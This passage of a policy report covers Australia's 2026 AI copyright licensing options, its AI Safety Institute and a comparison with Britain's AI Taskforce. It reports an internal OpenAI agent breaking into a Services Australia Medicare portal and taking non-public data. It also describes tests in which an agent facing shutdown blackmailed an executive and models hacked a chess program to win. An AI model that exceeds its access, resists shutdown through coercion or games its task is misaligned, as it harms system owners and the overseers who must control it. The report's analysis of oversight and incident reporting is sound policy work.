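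Australian copyright law mainly covers copying done in Australia, but under international treaties it protects foreign works as well as local ones. An American company that trains on Australian novels in Texas is mainly subject to American law. If it moves the training to Sydney, it needs permission or an exception for every work it uses, most of which probably come from other countries. This helps explain why the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, published *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) and asked its readers to sign a statement against legalising such training.

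Running a finished model raises fewer of these problems than training one. In September, Anthropic signed its first Australian data centre deal, for part of a proposed $32 billion site in Queensland. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expected to run its Claude models there but not train them unless the law changes.

### The exception the government rejected

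In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, suggested in an interim report a copyright exception for text and data mining, which means using computers to find patterns in large collections of material. The Copyright Act already allows "fair dealing" with a work for a few listed purposes, such as criticism and news reporting, and the proposal would have added text and data mining to the list. Developers in Australia could then have trained AI models on copyright works without permission or licence fees, according to the National Law Review. The European Union and Singapore have versions of this exception.

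The government rejected the proposal on 26 October 2025, saying this gave creators certainty. However, Mallesons' *Creators first?* (2025) describes the exception that ministers ruled out as "broad", which leaves some room for a narrower one. The Commission then became more cautious. In its final report in December, it called changes to copyright law "premature" and recommended monitoring the issue for three years first, according to York Park Group's *Copyright was built for humans. AI has changed the context*.

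Rejecting the exception left the existing law in place, so developers still generally need a licence. It did not make licences easier to get, and the government turned to that problem next.

### The Attorney-General's consultation and the Office

Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's department already had a Copyright and AI Reference Group, made up of organisations and individuals with an interest in the subject. The government called a two-day meeting of the group from 27 October 2025 to discuss a paid collective licensing framework, Bloomberg Law's *Australia Explores Copyright Law Changes to Meet AI Challenges* (2025) reported. The Attorney-General's Department listed three priorities for the group:

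- fair and legal ways to use copyright material in AI, including licensing
- how copyright applies to material that people make with AI
- cheaper enforcement when AI outputs infringe copyright, possibly through a small claims forum.

The department then sent members a consultation paper with three licensing options. Option A kept licensing voluntary, while Options B and C would have introduced a statutory licence and extended collective licensing, both explained below.

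Rowland kept responsibility for the copyright work when the Office opened in July. In his speech, Albanese said the law would make clear that artists keep control of their work, including its price. No public document appears to explain in any detail how Rowland's department and the Office divide the writing of that law.

The division of responsibility became less clear in September, when the Prime Minister's department ran its own consultation through the Office's web pages. Its paper includes support for "writers, musicians, artists and journalists" among its conditions for AI training, so creators now had to persuade two departments. Rowland's department has the copyright expertise, and amendments to the Copyright Act would normally be her responsibility. The Office has to fit those amendments into a bill that also covers electricity and water, so it has a say in when the copyright question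 must be settled.

### What AI companies asked for

Anthropic's lobbying is the best documented. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Treasurer Jim Chalmers in April to discuss entering the Australian market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026), an AFP report. Two days before Albanese's speech, Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026) reported that $21.6bn of investment was at stake. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that the company also wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before listing on the stock exchange.

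On the morning of the speech, AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "said to be offering" a pool of money to pay for content in return for a simple system for making overall deals with its owners. The trade publication gave no amount and named no source, so the report is better evidence of the kind of arrangement Anthropic wanted than of what it would pay.

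Anthropic's special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it was "technically impossible" to license every piece of content needed to train models in Australia. The Australian company Trellis Data argued that the country could build competitive models without weakening copyright. Neely (2026) points out in *Technically impossible* that both can be right, because a narrow commercial model needs much less material than a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). Bleich's argument is strong for the open web, where millions of people own small amounts of text and many are hard to find, but weaker for books, recorded music and newspapers, whose owners are often organised and easy to contact.

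OpenAI took a similar position. Its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said in September that the company "isn't ready" to discuss local training while copyright remained an obstacle. But OpenAI had already agreed to be a major customer of a planned Australian data centre, and Anthropic signed its Queensland deal without waiting for a change in the law. Much of the investment therefore seems likely to come anyway. The copyright dispute mainly affects whether companies train models in these centres or only run them.

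### The September proposals

The consultation paper promises to help creative and media workers "to thrive", which is vaguer than Albanese's promise in July of control over the use and price of their work. On 15 September, three days before the consultation opened, independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of confidential documents called *AI on Australian Terms*, which contained more specific proposals. Information Age describes them as government proposals, which does not show whether the Office or Rowland's department wrote them.

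Under the first option, an AI company could train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made financial deals with enough rights companies. Under the second, it would sign deals with collecting societies and other rights holders' organisations. A collecting society licenses many owners' works together and passes on the payments. Its deal could also cover non-members in the same industry. Under either option, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work.

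Pocock said this "flips the protection on copyright". Shadow attorney-general Michaelia Cash called it a text and data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". Her description fits the first option well, because a company could use some people's work without paying them. The second option is closer to a paid licence, though it would still cover the work of people who had not agreed to it. Labor replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

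The first option is hard to reconcile with Albanese's July speech. A novelist whose publisher has no deal could keep her book out of AI training by protecting it, but she would have no control over its price if she left it unprotected. The second option would pay her a price negotiated by an organisation she had not joined.

Later accounts describe the options differently. In November, Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) listed a central fund for creators, paid for by AI companies, and a minimum number of deals. The minimum number of deals also appears in the earlier version. The government may have changed its proposals after September, or the accounts may describe different drafts.

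### How creators and publishers responded

Writers and musicians rallied at Parliament House on 1 July, two weeks before the Office existed. Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors said that anyone who wants to use someone's work needs permission, and accused technology companies of offering "chump change" (ArtistDirect, *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms*, 2026). Annabelle Herd, who heads the recording industry association ARIA, asked the government to "hold the line it drew in October". She said the music industry already had a sophisticated system for licensing online use and wanted to license AI use too. After Albanese's speech, she told AI companies it was time "to get on with licensing" (Jenke, *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*, 2026).

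APRA AMCOS, which represents Australian songwriters, says no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, wants AI training to happen in Australia if companies properly license the material they use, and told them, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." His position is compatible with both of the Office's aims if companies accept the price.

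News publishers were just as worried about the default. News Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, published a letter to Albanese dated 19 October, signed by organisations from several creative industries. The signatories objected to having to opt out through registries or robots.txt, a file on a website that asks automated programs to stay away. One weakness is that the file covers only the site it is on, so an author's own file does not protect a pirated copy of their book that someone else has posted on another site.

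The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), whose members include film, music and publishing groups, told Albanese in November that the proposals would breach Australia's free trade agreement with the United States and several copyright treaties. This argument is less convincing as an objection to every exception, since the EU and Singapore have exceptions and belong to the main treaties. The coalition's complaint about a fund reserved for Australians is stronger, because these agreements generally require a country to treat foreign copyright owners no worse than its own.

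Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, warned that Australia could become a "tax haven" for AI companies. He had led the work on the News Media Bargaining Code, which got Google and Meta to pay Australian media companies. He wanted AI companies to negotiate or go to court, and said supermarkets and streaming services already dealt with far more suppliers. The comparison works well for music, where a few labels and societies control most of the rights, but less well for the millions of websites in a typical training collection.

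Technology companies disagree about copyright reform. In its submission to the Attorney-General's consultation, the industry body AIIA (2025) supported voluntary licensing because it is flexible and already producing commercial agreements. It opposed the other two options as inflexible and likely to deter investment. This position is closer to ARIA's than to what Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, disagreed with much of the creative sector by supporting extended collective licensing. It argued that smaller copyright holders could not get access to licensing without reform.

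### The licensing routes compared

The table includes both the Attorney-General's options and the later proposals.

| Route | How a company gets permission | Can a creator refuse? | Change needed in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual deals | It negotiates with each owner | Yes | None |
| Voluntary collective licence | A society licenses works for owners who have authorised it | Yes, by not authorising it | None |
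| Extended collective licence | A society also licenses works by non-members | Yes, by opting out | An amendment letting societies license non-members' work, with rules for opting out |
| Statutory licence | The Copyright Act permits the use in return for payment | No | An amendment creating the licence and a way to set the price |
| Minimum number of deals | It signs enough deals, then can use other unprotected work | Only by protecting the work | A new exception with conditions |
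| Central fund | It pays into a fund for creators | Unclear | A new permission to use the work, and rules for collecting and sharing the money |

IT Brief Australia lists individual deals between Google and the news agency AAP, and between OpenAI and both The Guardian and News Corp. These seem to contradict APRA AMCOS's statement that no platform had asked for a licence, unless it meant music licences or was excluding deals that only let a chatbot show current news. Large publishers can afford to negotiate, but AI companies have little reason to approach writers with few readers.

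**Voluntary collective licences** reduce this cost. Copyright Agency (2026), which licenses text and images, consulted its members on licences for AI developers as well as businesses. It had already extended its business licence in May 2025 to let staff put news content into AI prompts. But a voluntary licence never covers everyone, and Bleich's objection was about the works left out.

**Extended collective licences** fill much of that gap by covering non-members who do not opt out. Thomsons' *The copyright dilemma of AI* notes that an owner who opts out can still negotiate separately without a compulsory licence undercutting the price. The law firm adds that the licence becomes less valuable to developers if many owners opt out.

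**Statutory licences** give companies the most certainty but leave creators with the least control. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* explains that Australia already has several, including one for schools and universities. The defining feature of such a licence, according to Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG 'Copyright and AI Consultation Paper'* (2025), is that owners cannot refuse it. If owners and users cannot agree on a price under the existing schemes, the Copyright Tribunal can usually set one. Unlike a school photocopying a chapter, which rarely competes with the author, an AI model may produce competing books.

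If AI companies license books through individual deals, a novelist who self-publishes and belongs to no collecting society will probably never hear from one, and without a deal no company can legally copy her book in Australia. Under an extended licence, a company can use her book unless she opts out, and the collecting society owes her a share of the fees. Under a statutory licence, she is also paid but cannot refuse. If a company needs only a minimum number of deals, it can sign with a few large publishers and use her book without her permission or any payment.

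The Constitution also limits these choices. The federal Parliament can acquire property only "on just terms", and Sims suggested that overseas owners might challenge the proposals on this ground. A licence with a fair price would probably be easier to defend than a rule that leaves some owners unpaid. A compulsory fund might need a separate tax Act. In 1993 the High Court struck down a levy on blank tapes that was meant to compensate copyright owners, because the levy was a tax and Parliament had put it in an Act that dealt with other subjects.

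Extended licensing probably comes closest to serving both of the Office's aims, if opting out is easy and applies to the work itself, wherever a company finds it. But Australian societies can license foreign works only if their overseas partners or a new law give them the right. UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) describes an alternative, which academics proposed in October, as a framework that would not turn "back the clock on AI".

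### What had been decided by December

The government's only firm decision, made in October 2025, was to reject a broad text and data mining exception. It had not chosen a licensing route or amended the Copyright Act for AI training, and it was still consulting ahead of the bill planned for early 2027.

A committee of both houses of Parliament tabled its final report on AI on 24 November. According to Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, recommendation 31 was to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that break the rules. The committee also called for companies to be open about their training data, which would help creators find out whether a company had used their work. It did not say how payment would work. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*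 (2026), the songwriters' body APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control.

The recommendation covers only training "in Australia", which is a large gap because the biggest models have mostly been trained elsewhere. If the price is too high, companies can stay overseas and Australian creators may earn nothing from the new scheme, while a very low price may attract training but will give creators little in return for the control they lose. The Office would have to advise ministers on the price with very little public evidence about what companies would pay.

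The dispute may also go to court. Four days before the committee reported, Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Bansal points out that a payment scheme would let a company train its models once it pays, while creators in a class action would argue that the company needed their consent first. They would probably also have to show that a company did some of the copying in Australia, or otherwise infringed Australian copyright. A new licensing law might not settle claims about past training unless Parliament wrote it to do so.

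## AI safety, security and incidents

The Office's published mandate does not mention the safety of AI models. When Albanese announced the Office in July, ministers expected the AI Safety Institute to handle risks from the models and the security agencies to handle hackers and hostile states. By November he had added safety and security duties for AI developers to the bill that the Office is helping to prepare. He did this after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, which the government did not learn about until September.

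### The AI Safety Institute

Industry Minister Tim Ayres and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the National AI Plan. Their media release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, describes a mainly technical role. The Institute tests what new AI systems can do, publishes research, advises where laws might need updating and works with similar institutes in other countries.

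Some of the risks it studies come from how models behave when nobody is misusing them. AAP's *Cheating deceiving govt pledges to probe AI risks* describes two tests. In one, an AI agent facing a shutdown blackmailed an executive to prevent it. In the other, models told to beat a powerful chess program cheated by hacking it. Charlton said the most capable models were "showing early signs of deception". Researchers design such tests to put a model under pressure, so the results are better evidence of what it can do than of how often it would do it in ordinary use.

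The Institute is part of the industry department. The government committed about $30 million to it, but does not appear to have published its staff numbers. On 22 July, Fraser (2026), writing for a research centre on automated decision-making, called the recent appointment of a general manager an important milestone, so the Institute had only just appointed its head when the Office opened. A general manager in the industry department usually runs a branch, so the Institute's head would have about the same rank as Peter Good, the Office's second most senior official.

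The Office and the Institute appear to have no formal link, but their jobs overlap. The ministers also wanted the Institute to "coordinate timely and consistent action to protect Australians", and eight months later Albanese gave the Office the job of bringing together AI work across the government. The government has not publicly explained how they divide the work. A sensible division would be for the Institute to work out how dangerous a model is and for the Office to make sure that departments agree on a response. Ayres and Charlton link the two informally, since they set up the Institute and Albanese asked the Office to work closely with them.

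The release also promised that the Institute would be able to make sure AI companies comply with Australian law, which is confusing because the Institute is not a regulator. It can test a model and give the results to the responsible regulator, but it has no known power to make a company hand over an unreleased model, so for now it depends on companies' cooperation.

### Home Affairs, the Signals Directorate and Defence

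The Department of Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI. According to the safety chapter of the National AI Plan (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), Home Affairs has worked on protecting critical infrastructure and coordinates a group of agencies on AI and synthetic biology, because of fears that AI could help someone make a dangerous organism. It also oversees the security rules that federal departments must follow before they authorise an AI system. The Nightly's *Government plan raises fears AI will exacerbate national security challenges* reports that the plan tasks Home Affairs and law enforcement agencies with reducing the most serious risks from AI.

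The National Cyber Security Coordinator, an official in Home Affairs, coordinates the government's response to major cyber incidents. The Australian Signals Directorate, the signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency in the defence portfolio, does more of the technical work.

The Directorate was warning about AI before the Office existed. In June, Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) reported that the Directorate had joined other agencies in a statement about AI-powered attacks. In October, the Directorate called the threat "unprecedented", according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). It had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than the year before, and said that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies. The rise in warnings may partly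 reflect better detection, but the Directorate also said hackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale.

Defence Minister Richard Marles responded by urging people to update their computers. Baker McKenzie noted that Albanese had called AI a "critical and urgent innovation priority" for defence and national security. However, he gave the Office no part in that work.

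Most of this advice is to do ordinary cybersecurity work faster because of AI. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* describes a federal advisory that tells government bodies to fix known weaknesses, isolate old systems and prepare for incidents. This is good advice whoever the attacker is, but it doesn't help an agency decide what to do when a company's own model has broken into a system without anyone telling it to.

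### The OpenAI breach

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then broke into a Services Australia data portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia runs the public health insurance scheme.

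This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, released them in Parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Some reports, including TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

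OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings. It said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or passwords. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information but reports that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" to the country's network.

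OpenAI confirmed the main facts in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it apologised for its models' unauthorised access to government websites and for its own response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

| Date (2026) | Event |
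|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
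| 24 September | The Prime Minister's department publishes terms of reference for a review |
| 29 September | News of OpenAI's apology reaches Australia |
| 10 November | The government releases the review's recommendations and announces a regulator |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find and document the breach, which it did by retrospectively checking billions of training and evaluation runs, and then about four more weeks to tell anyone in Australia. The time it took to find the breach is partly excusable, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, though it raises the question of why nobody was watching the agent more closely. The four weeks that followed are much harder to defend. Albanese complained that the company had alerted the government through a public inbox, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach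 ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026).

On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed a further incident. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed similar incidents outside Australia.

### Who led the response

Services Australia led the technical response in the first days. Its cybersecurity team checked OpenAI's report, brought in specialists to confirm the vulnerability and worked on securing the portal. The government later set up a taskforce. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the government also ordered departments to urgently check the security of their outdated computer systems.

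The Prime Minister's department (PM&C) led the review of what had gone wrong. Its *Terms of Reference* names four partners: the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. It does not name the Office of AI, and there appears to be no public evidence that the Office took part in the September response.

The Office may still have contributed to the review. It is part of the department that led the review, cyber policy is Hanson's field, and one purpose of the review was to inform the AI standards. But the department presented the review as its own work and gave the Office no visible responsibility for it.

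On coordination, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which the government at first withheld and later published, found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider consequences for policy and regulation early enough.

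OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia largely treated it as one, checking whether the weakness was real and starting to fix it. That would have been most of the work for an ordinary vulnerability report, but this email also meant that an American company had lost control of an AI agent, which had then entered an Australian government system. Someone needed to ask whether the agent had entered other systems, whether the company had broken the law and what ministers should tell the public. The AI Safety Institute was the obvious body to consult about the model's behaviour, but it did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

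When the news did reach ministers' offices, their staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

There is little reason to think the Office should have run the response, since it started small and has no known technical team. It could still help in a smaller way by getting Services Australia, the Directorate and every other agency to agree on when they must call the Institute. The department recommended better information sharing between the technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, but agencies can easily accept such a recommendation and then forget it. Compliance would be easier to check with a rule such as "call the Institute the same day if an AI agent may have acted without instructions".

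### The September paper and the case for hosting AI training

The Office's consultation on data centres and AI training opened on 18 September, about a day before the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach, so officials probably did not know about the breach when they wrote the consultation paper.

The PM&C paper includes "Conditions for AI training", which cover local skills, research, creative work and security. The security condition is headed "Australia's security and safety will benefit from AI training", which reads oddly as a condition because it is an argument for attracting the industry. The government does not seem to have decided on compulsory incident reporting by then, since the later review still recommended that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

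The argument for hosting is that Australia needs secure domestic data centres, and partnerships with the companies that build frontier models, to develop and use AI on its own terms. In the paper's introduction, the department calls data centre investment essential to national security and suggests that Australia, as a trusted member of the Five Eyes, could provide computing for its region.

The breach led the department to add another argument for encouraging frontier companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia. In the review, it recommended that the government continue to do so in order to "maximise leverage" with them. This might work because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a training site in Queensland has equipment, staff and contracts there, and cannot easily leave if a regulator demands an inspection, whereas a company whose only presence in Australia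 is its customers can threaten to stop serving them.

Some officials seem keen to move quickly. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported that the government wanted frontier training in Australia and that its cyber chief was pushing Anthropic and OpenAI. According to AAP, one American company also aimed to make Australia its second home for training and was telling data centre developers it would buy any capacity they could deliver by mid-2027.

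There are several good objections to the security argument:

- **Ownership.** A model trained in Queensland would still belong to an American company and be subject to American law. Hosting the computers does not give the Australian government a right to use the model, inspect it or keep it running in a crisis.
- **Leverage in both directions.** A government that depends on a company's investment may be slower to punish it. Anthropic has already tied its planned spending to changes in copyright law, and it could do the same with safety rules.
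- **A new target.** The files that make up a frontier model are valuable to foreign intelligence services. Training one in Australia would give the Directorate something else to protect from the hackers it warned about in October.
- **Location.** OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal over the internet. Having a training site in the country would not have stopped it.

The United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, takes the first objection further in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*. It argues that Australia has no credible way to become self-sufficient in AI because it lacks the concentration of computing, talent and capital needed to build frontier models. The centre instead wants the government to secure access to the same AI capabilities that are available inside the United States, and reliable American help with running models in Australia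 for sensitive uses.

This is a strong challenge to the consultation paper because neither of these requires training to take place in Australia. A hospital or an intelligence agency needs a finished model that it can keep using, and where the company trained it matters much less. However, Australia could offer hosting as part of a deal for guaranteed access, so the centre's argument does not rule hosting out. It does suggest that the government should get the guarantee in writing before counting the data centre as a security benefit.

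The department's own recommendations also slightly weaken the case for a training site. It recommends that the government explore secondments and technical placements with AI companies and work with the Australian taskforce that OpenAI promised in its apology. These would give officials some of the knowledge and contacts that a training site is supposed to bring, at much lower cost and without the wait for construction.

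Hosting probably gives Australia some extra influence over the companies that come, but none over those that stay away. Safety duties that applied only to local training sites would not have covered the June breach unless OpenAI had been training that agent in Australia. A duty on any company that does business in Australia would cover far more of the risk.

### What the government changed afterwards

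On 10 November, Albanese said AI companies would have to follow mandatory safeguards when operating in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Under the main proposals listed in White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, developers would have to assess the risks of their models, protect them during development and use, disclose their safety and security frameworks, allow outside evaluation and report incidents to the government.

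According to Information Age, the planned regulator could penalise a company that broke these rules, refused independent checks or failed to report a cybersecurity incident "rapidly". This would largely solve the AI Safety Institute's access problem, because a company that refused to let it assess a model could face a penalty.

"Rapidly" is still too vague to enforce. The reporting period could start when an agent breaks in, when the company notices or when its staff confirm what happened. Under a rule of 72 hours from confirmation, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August, if its internal record of 12 August counted as confirmation. But that rule would not have required it to look for the breach. The bill therefore also needs to require companies to monitor their agents, because companies that don't look for breaches will have fewer to report.

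The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and said it had begun to carry them out. One was to consider changes to criminal law, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Existing computer crimes generally depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are hard to apply when an agent does something nobody at the company planned. The new offence would depend instead on whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the Minister for Cybersecurity and Home Affairs, said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was dangerous.

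Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Several AI experts had called for a prosecution.

Marles said the review showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". This fairly summarises the department's findings on malicious attacks but omits its finding on incidents like this one.

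The table shows how the main responsibilities would change under the November plans.

| Body | Role before the breach | Change announced or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Testing and advice | Independent assessments that companies cannot refuse without risking a penalty |
| National Cyber Security Coordinator | Coordinating the response to major cyber incidents | Better information sharing with technical agencies |
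| AI safety regulator | Did not exist | Enforcing the new safety and security duties |
| Office of AI | Coordinating the design of the AI standards | No announced role in incidents, but the standards would now cover model safety |

The last row matters most for the Office. Because the safety duties are in the same bill as the data centre rules, the Office has to coordinate the industry department, Home Affairs and the security agencies on questions such as which models count as frontier models and who receives incident reports. A company that discovers a breach overnight should not have to work out whether to report it to the regulator, the Institute or the Directorate, or send another email to a public inbox.

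The Institute will also need more people. Prins Ralson, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the plan provided for the professionals who would test models and investigate incidents. Frontier companies pay such people far more than the public service does. Secondments could help fill the gap, but they would be awkward if the Institute had to judge a model made by a company lending it staff.

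## Similar offices in Britain, New South Wales and South Australia

Britain announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of its government on 21 July 2026, six days after Albanese announced the Office. New South Wales and South Australia already had offices with almost the same name as the federal one, and both appointed directors in late 2025. Britain's Taskforce is the closest match because it deals with national AI policy. The two state offices mostly help public servants use AI, which at federal level is mainly the finance portfolio's job.

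### Britain's AI Taskforce

Andy Burnham created the Taskforce in his first week as Prime Minister, as part of a large reorganisation, and put it in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the OPMC combines No. 10 (the Prime Minister's own office), a second headquarters called No. 10 North, and the core parts of the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office is Britain's nearest equivalent to the Prime Minister's department in Canberra. No. 10 employs political advisers as well as civil servants, so Angus Taylor's description of the Australian Office as an "office inside his own office" would describe the British Taskforce more accurately.

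Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, leads the OPMC. Louise Haigh, a senior minister who is First Secretary of State, provides political leadership (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*).

The Taskforce has a broader job than the Australian Office. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) makes it responsible for directing and implementing the government's AI strategy and for getting the public sector to adopt AI. The government wants it to learn from the Vaccines Taskforce, which worked on COVID-19 vaccines and answered to the Prime Minister. But the Vaccines Taskforce had one fairly clear goal and billions of pounds to spend on it. The AI Taskforce is supposed to transform public services and bring growth to the whole country, so its success will be much harder to judge.

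At least three people could claim to run the Taskforce. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. He also chairs a development project linking Oxford and Cambridge, so he probably does not manage the Taskforce from day to day. Ollie Ilott, the director general named in Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), is more likely to do that. A director general is roughly level with an Australian deputy secretary, so Ilott probably outranks Fergus Hanson, the head of the Australian Office.

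The third is Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence. The Cabinet Office said in July that he would "lead the Taskforce" and that it would report to both him and Romeo. This arrangement could easily become confusing, though it may mean that Narayan makes the political decisions and Ilott's team does the work.

*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Narayan attends Cabinet but is not a full member. He signed a September letter to a parliamentary committee as a minister of state, the rank below the secretaries of state who run departments (Narayan, 2026). He is still a more visible champion for AI than Australia's Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, because both have much wider portfolios.

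The Cabinet Office gave no staff number or budget for the Taskforce when it launched, and neither appears to have become public since. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That money pays for work done by several other bodies and is not the Taskforce's own budget.

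### The Taskforce and the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI models. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October. Burnham moved responsibility for the institute from the technology department to the OPMC, which also houses the Taskforce. The institute's Australian counterpart is in a different department from the Office.

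Neither British body appears to control the other, but they have shared a senior adviser. Jade Leung, who had been the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and the Institute's chief technology officer, gave up those full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would become security adviser to the Taskforce as well as the Institute's vice-chair. Someone with a post in both places can pass on a worrying test result without waiting for a formal report. But this arrangement depends heavily on one person, who was also taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Burnham had yet to choose a new AI adviser.

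The Institute can test some models before companies release them. In October its scientists were evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said the government had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to unreleased models, which suggests that the Institute still depends on their cooperation. Australia's planned regulator could penalise a company that refused an independent assessment. That would give Australia stronger formal powers than Britain has, but Australia does not yet have the law and has far fewer specialists.

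Britain had no plan for an incident like the Medicare breach, even with the specialists near the Prime Minister. In the same statement, Narayan said the government was "taking the first steps" towards deciding how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Institute was working on this with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department, which had taken over cyber security policy.

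In late November, Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. He asked the department to arrange an expert-led review of the attack, and asked Romeo to commission a review of every department's defences. His office did not announce a role for the Taskforce in either review, much as the Australian government left the Office of AI out of the terms of reference for its own review. Leaving such bodies out is reasonable in the first few days, when the people who run the damaged system know most about it, but less sensible later if the government has to decide what the incident means for its AI policy.

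On 30 November, Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. A Cabinet committee is a smaller group of ministers that can make decisions for the full Cabinet. The AI committee could give Ilott's officials a regular place to take disputes between departments, and each department would have to settle its position before a meeting.

### What became of the technology department

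Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023. Burnham's government abolished it, arguing that technology is the foundation of every industry and public service rather than a separate sector. The ministers who inherited the department's work explained how it was divided in a letter dated 8 September, included on the Science and Technology Committee's page *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The table draws mainly on Koopman's (2026) account of that letter in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

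| New home | Work it took over |
|---|---|
| OPMC and Cabinet Office | AI strategy, the AI Security Institute, and AI adoption across the civil service |
| Business department | AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics |
| Culture department | Cyber security, digital government, broadband and digital skills |
| The Prime Minister's office and the Treasury, jointly | The AI Economics Institute |

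Seven weeks after the announcement, ministers had not decided where to place a "small number of policy areas", and some staff did not know where they would work. Narayan works across the OPMC and the business department.

The culture department also took over the Government Digital Service, which modernises online public services and includes the government's AI incubator. Burnham therefore brought AI strategy to the centre of government while sending many of the people who build digital services to the culture department. If the Taskforce wants an agency to replace an old benefits system with one that uses AI, it will probably need people who work for another minister.

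### Arguments for and against centralising

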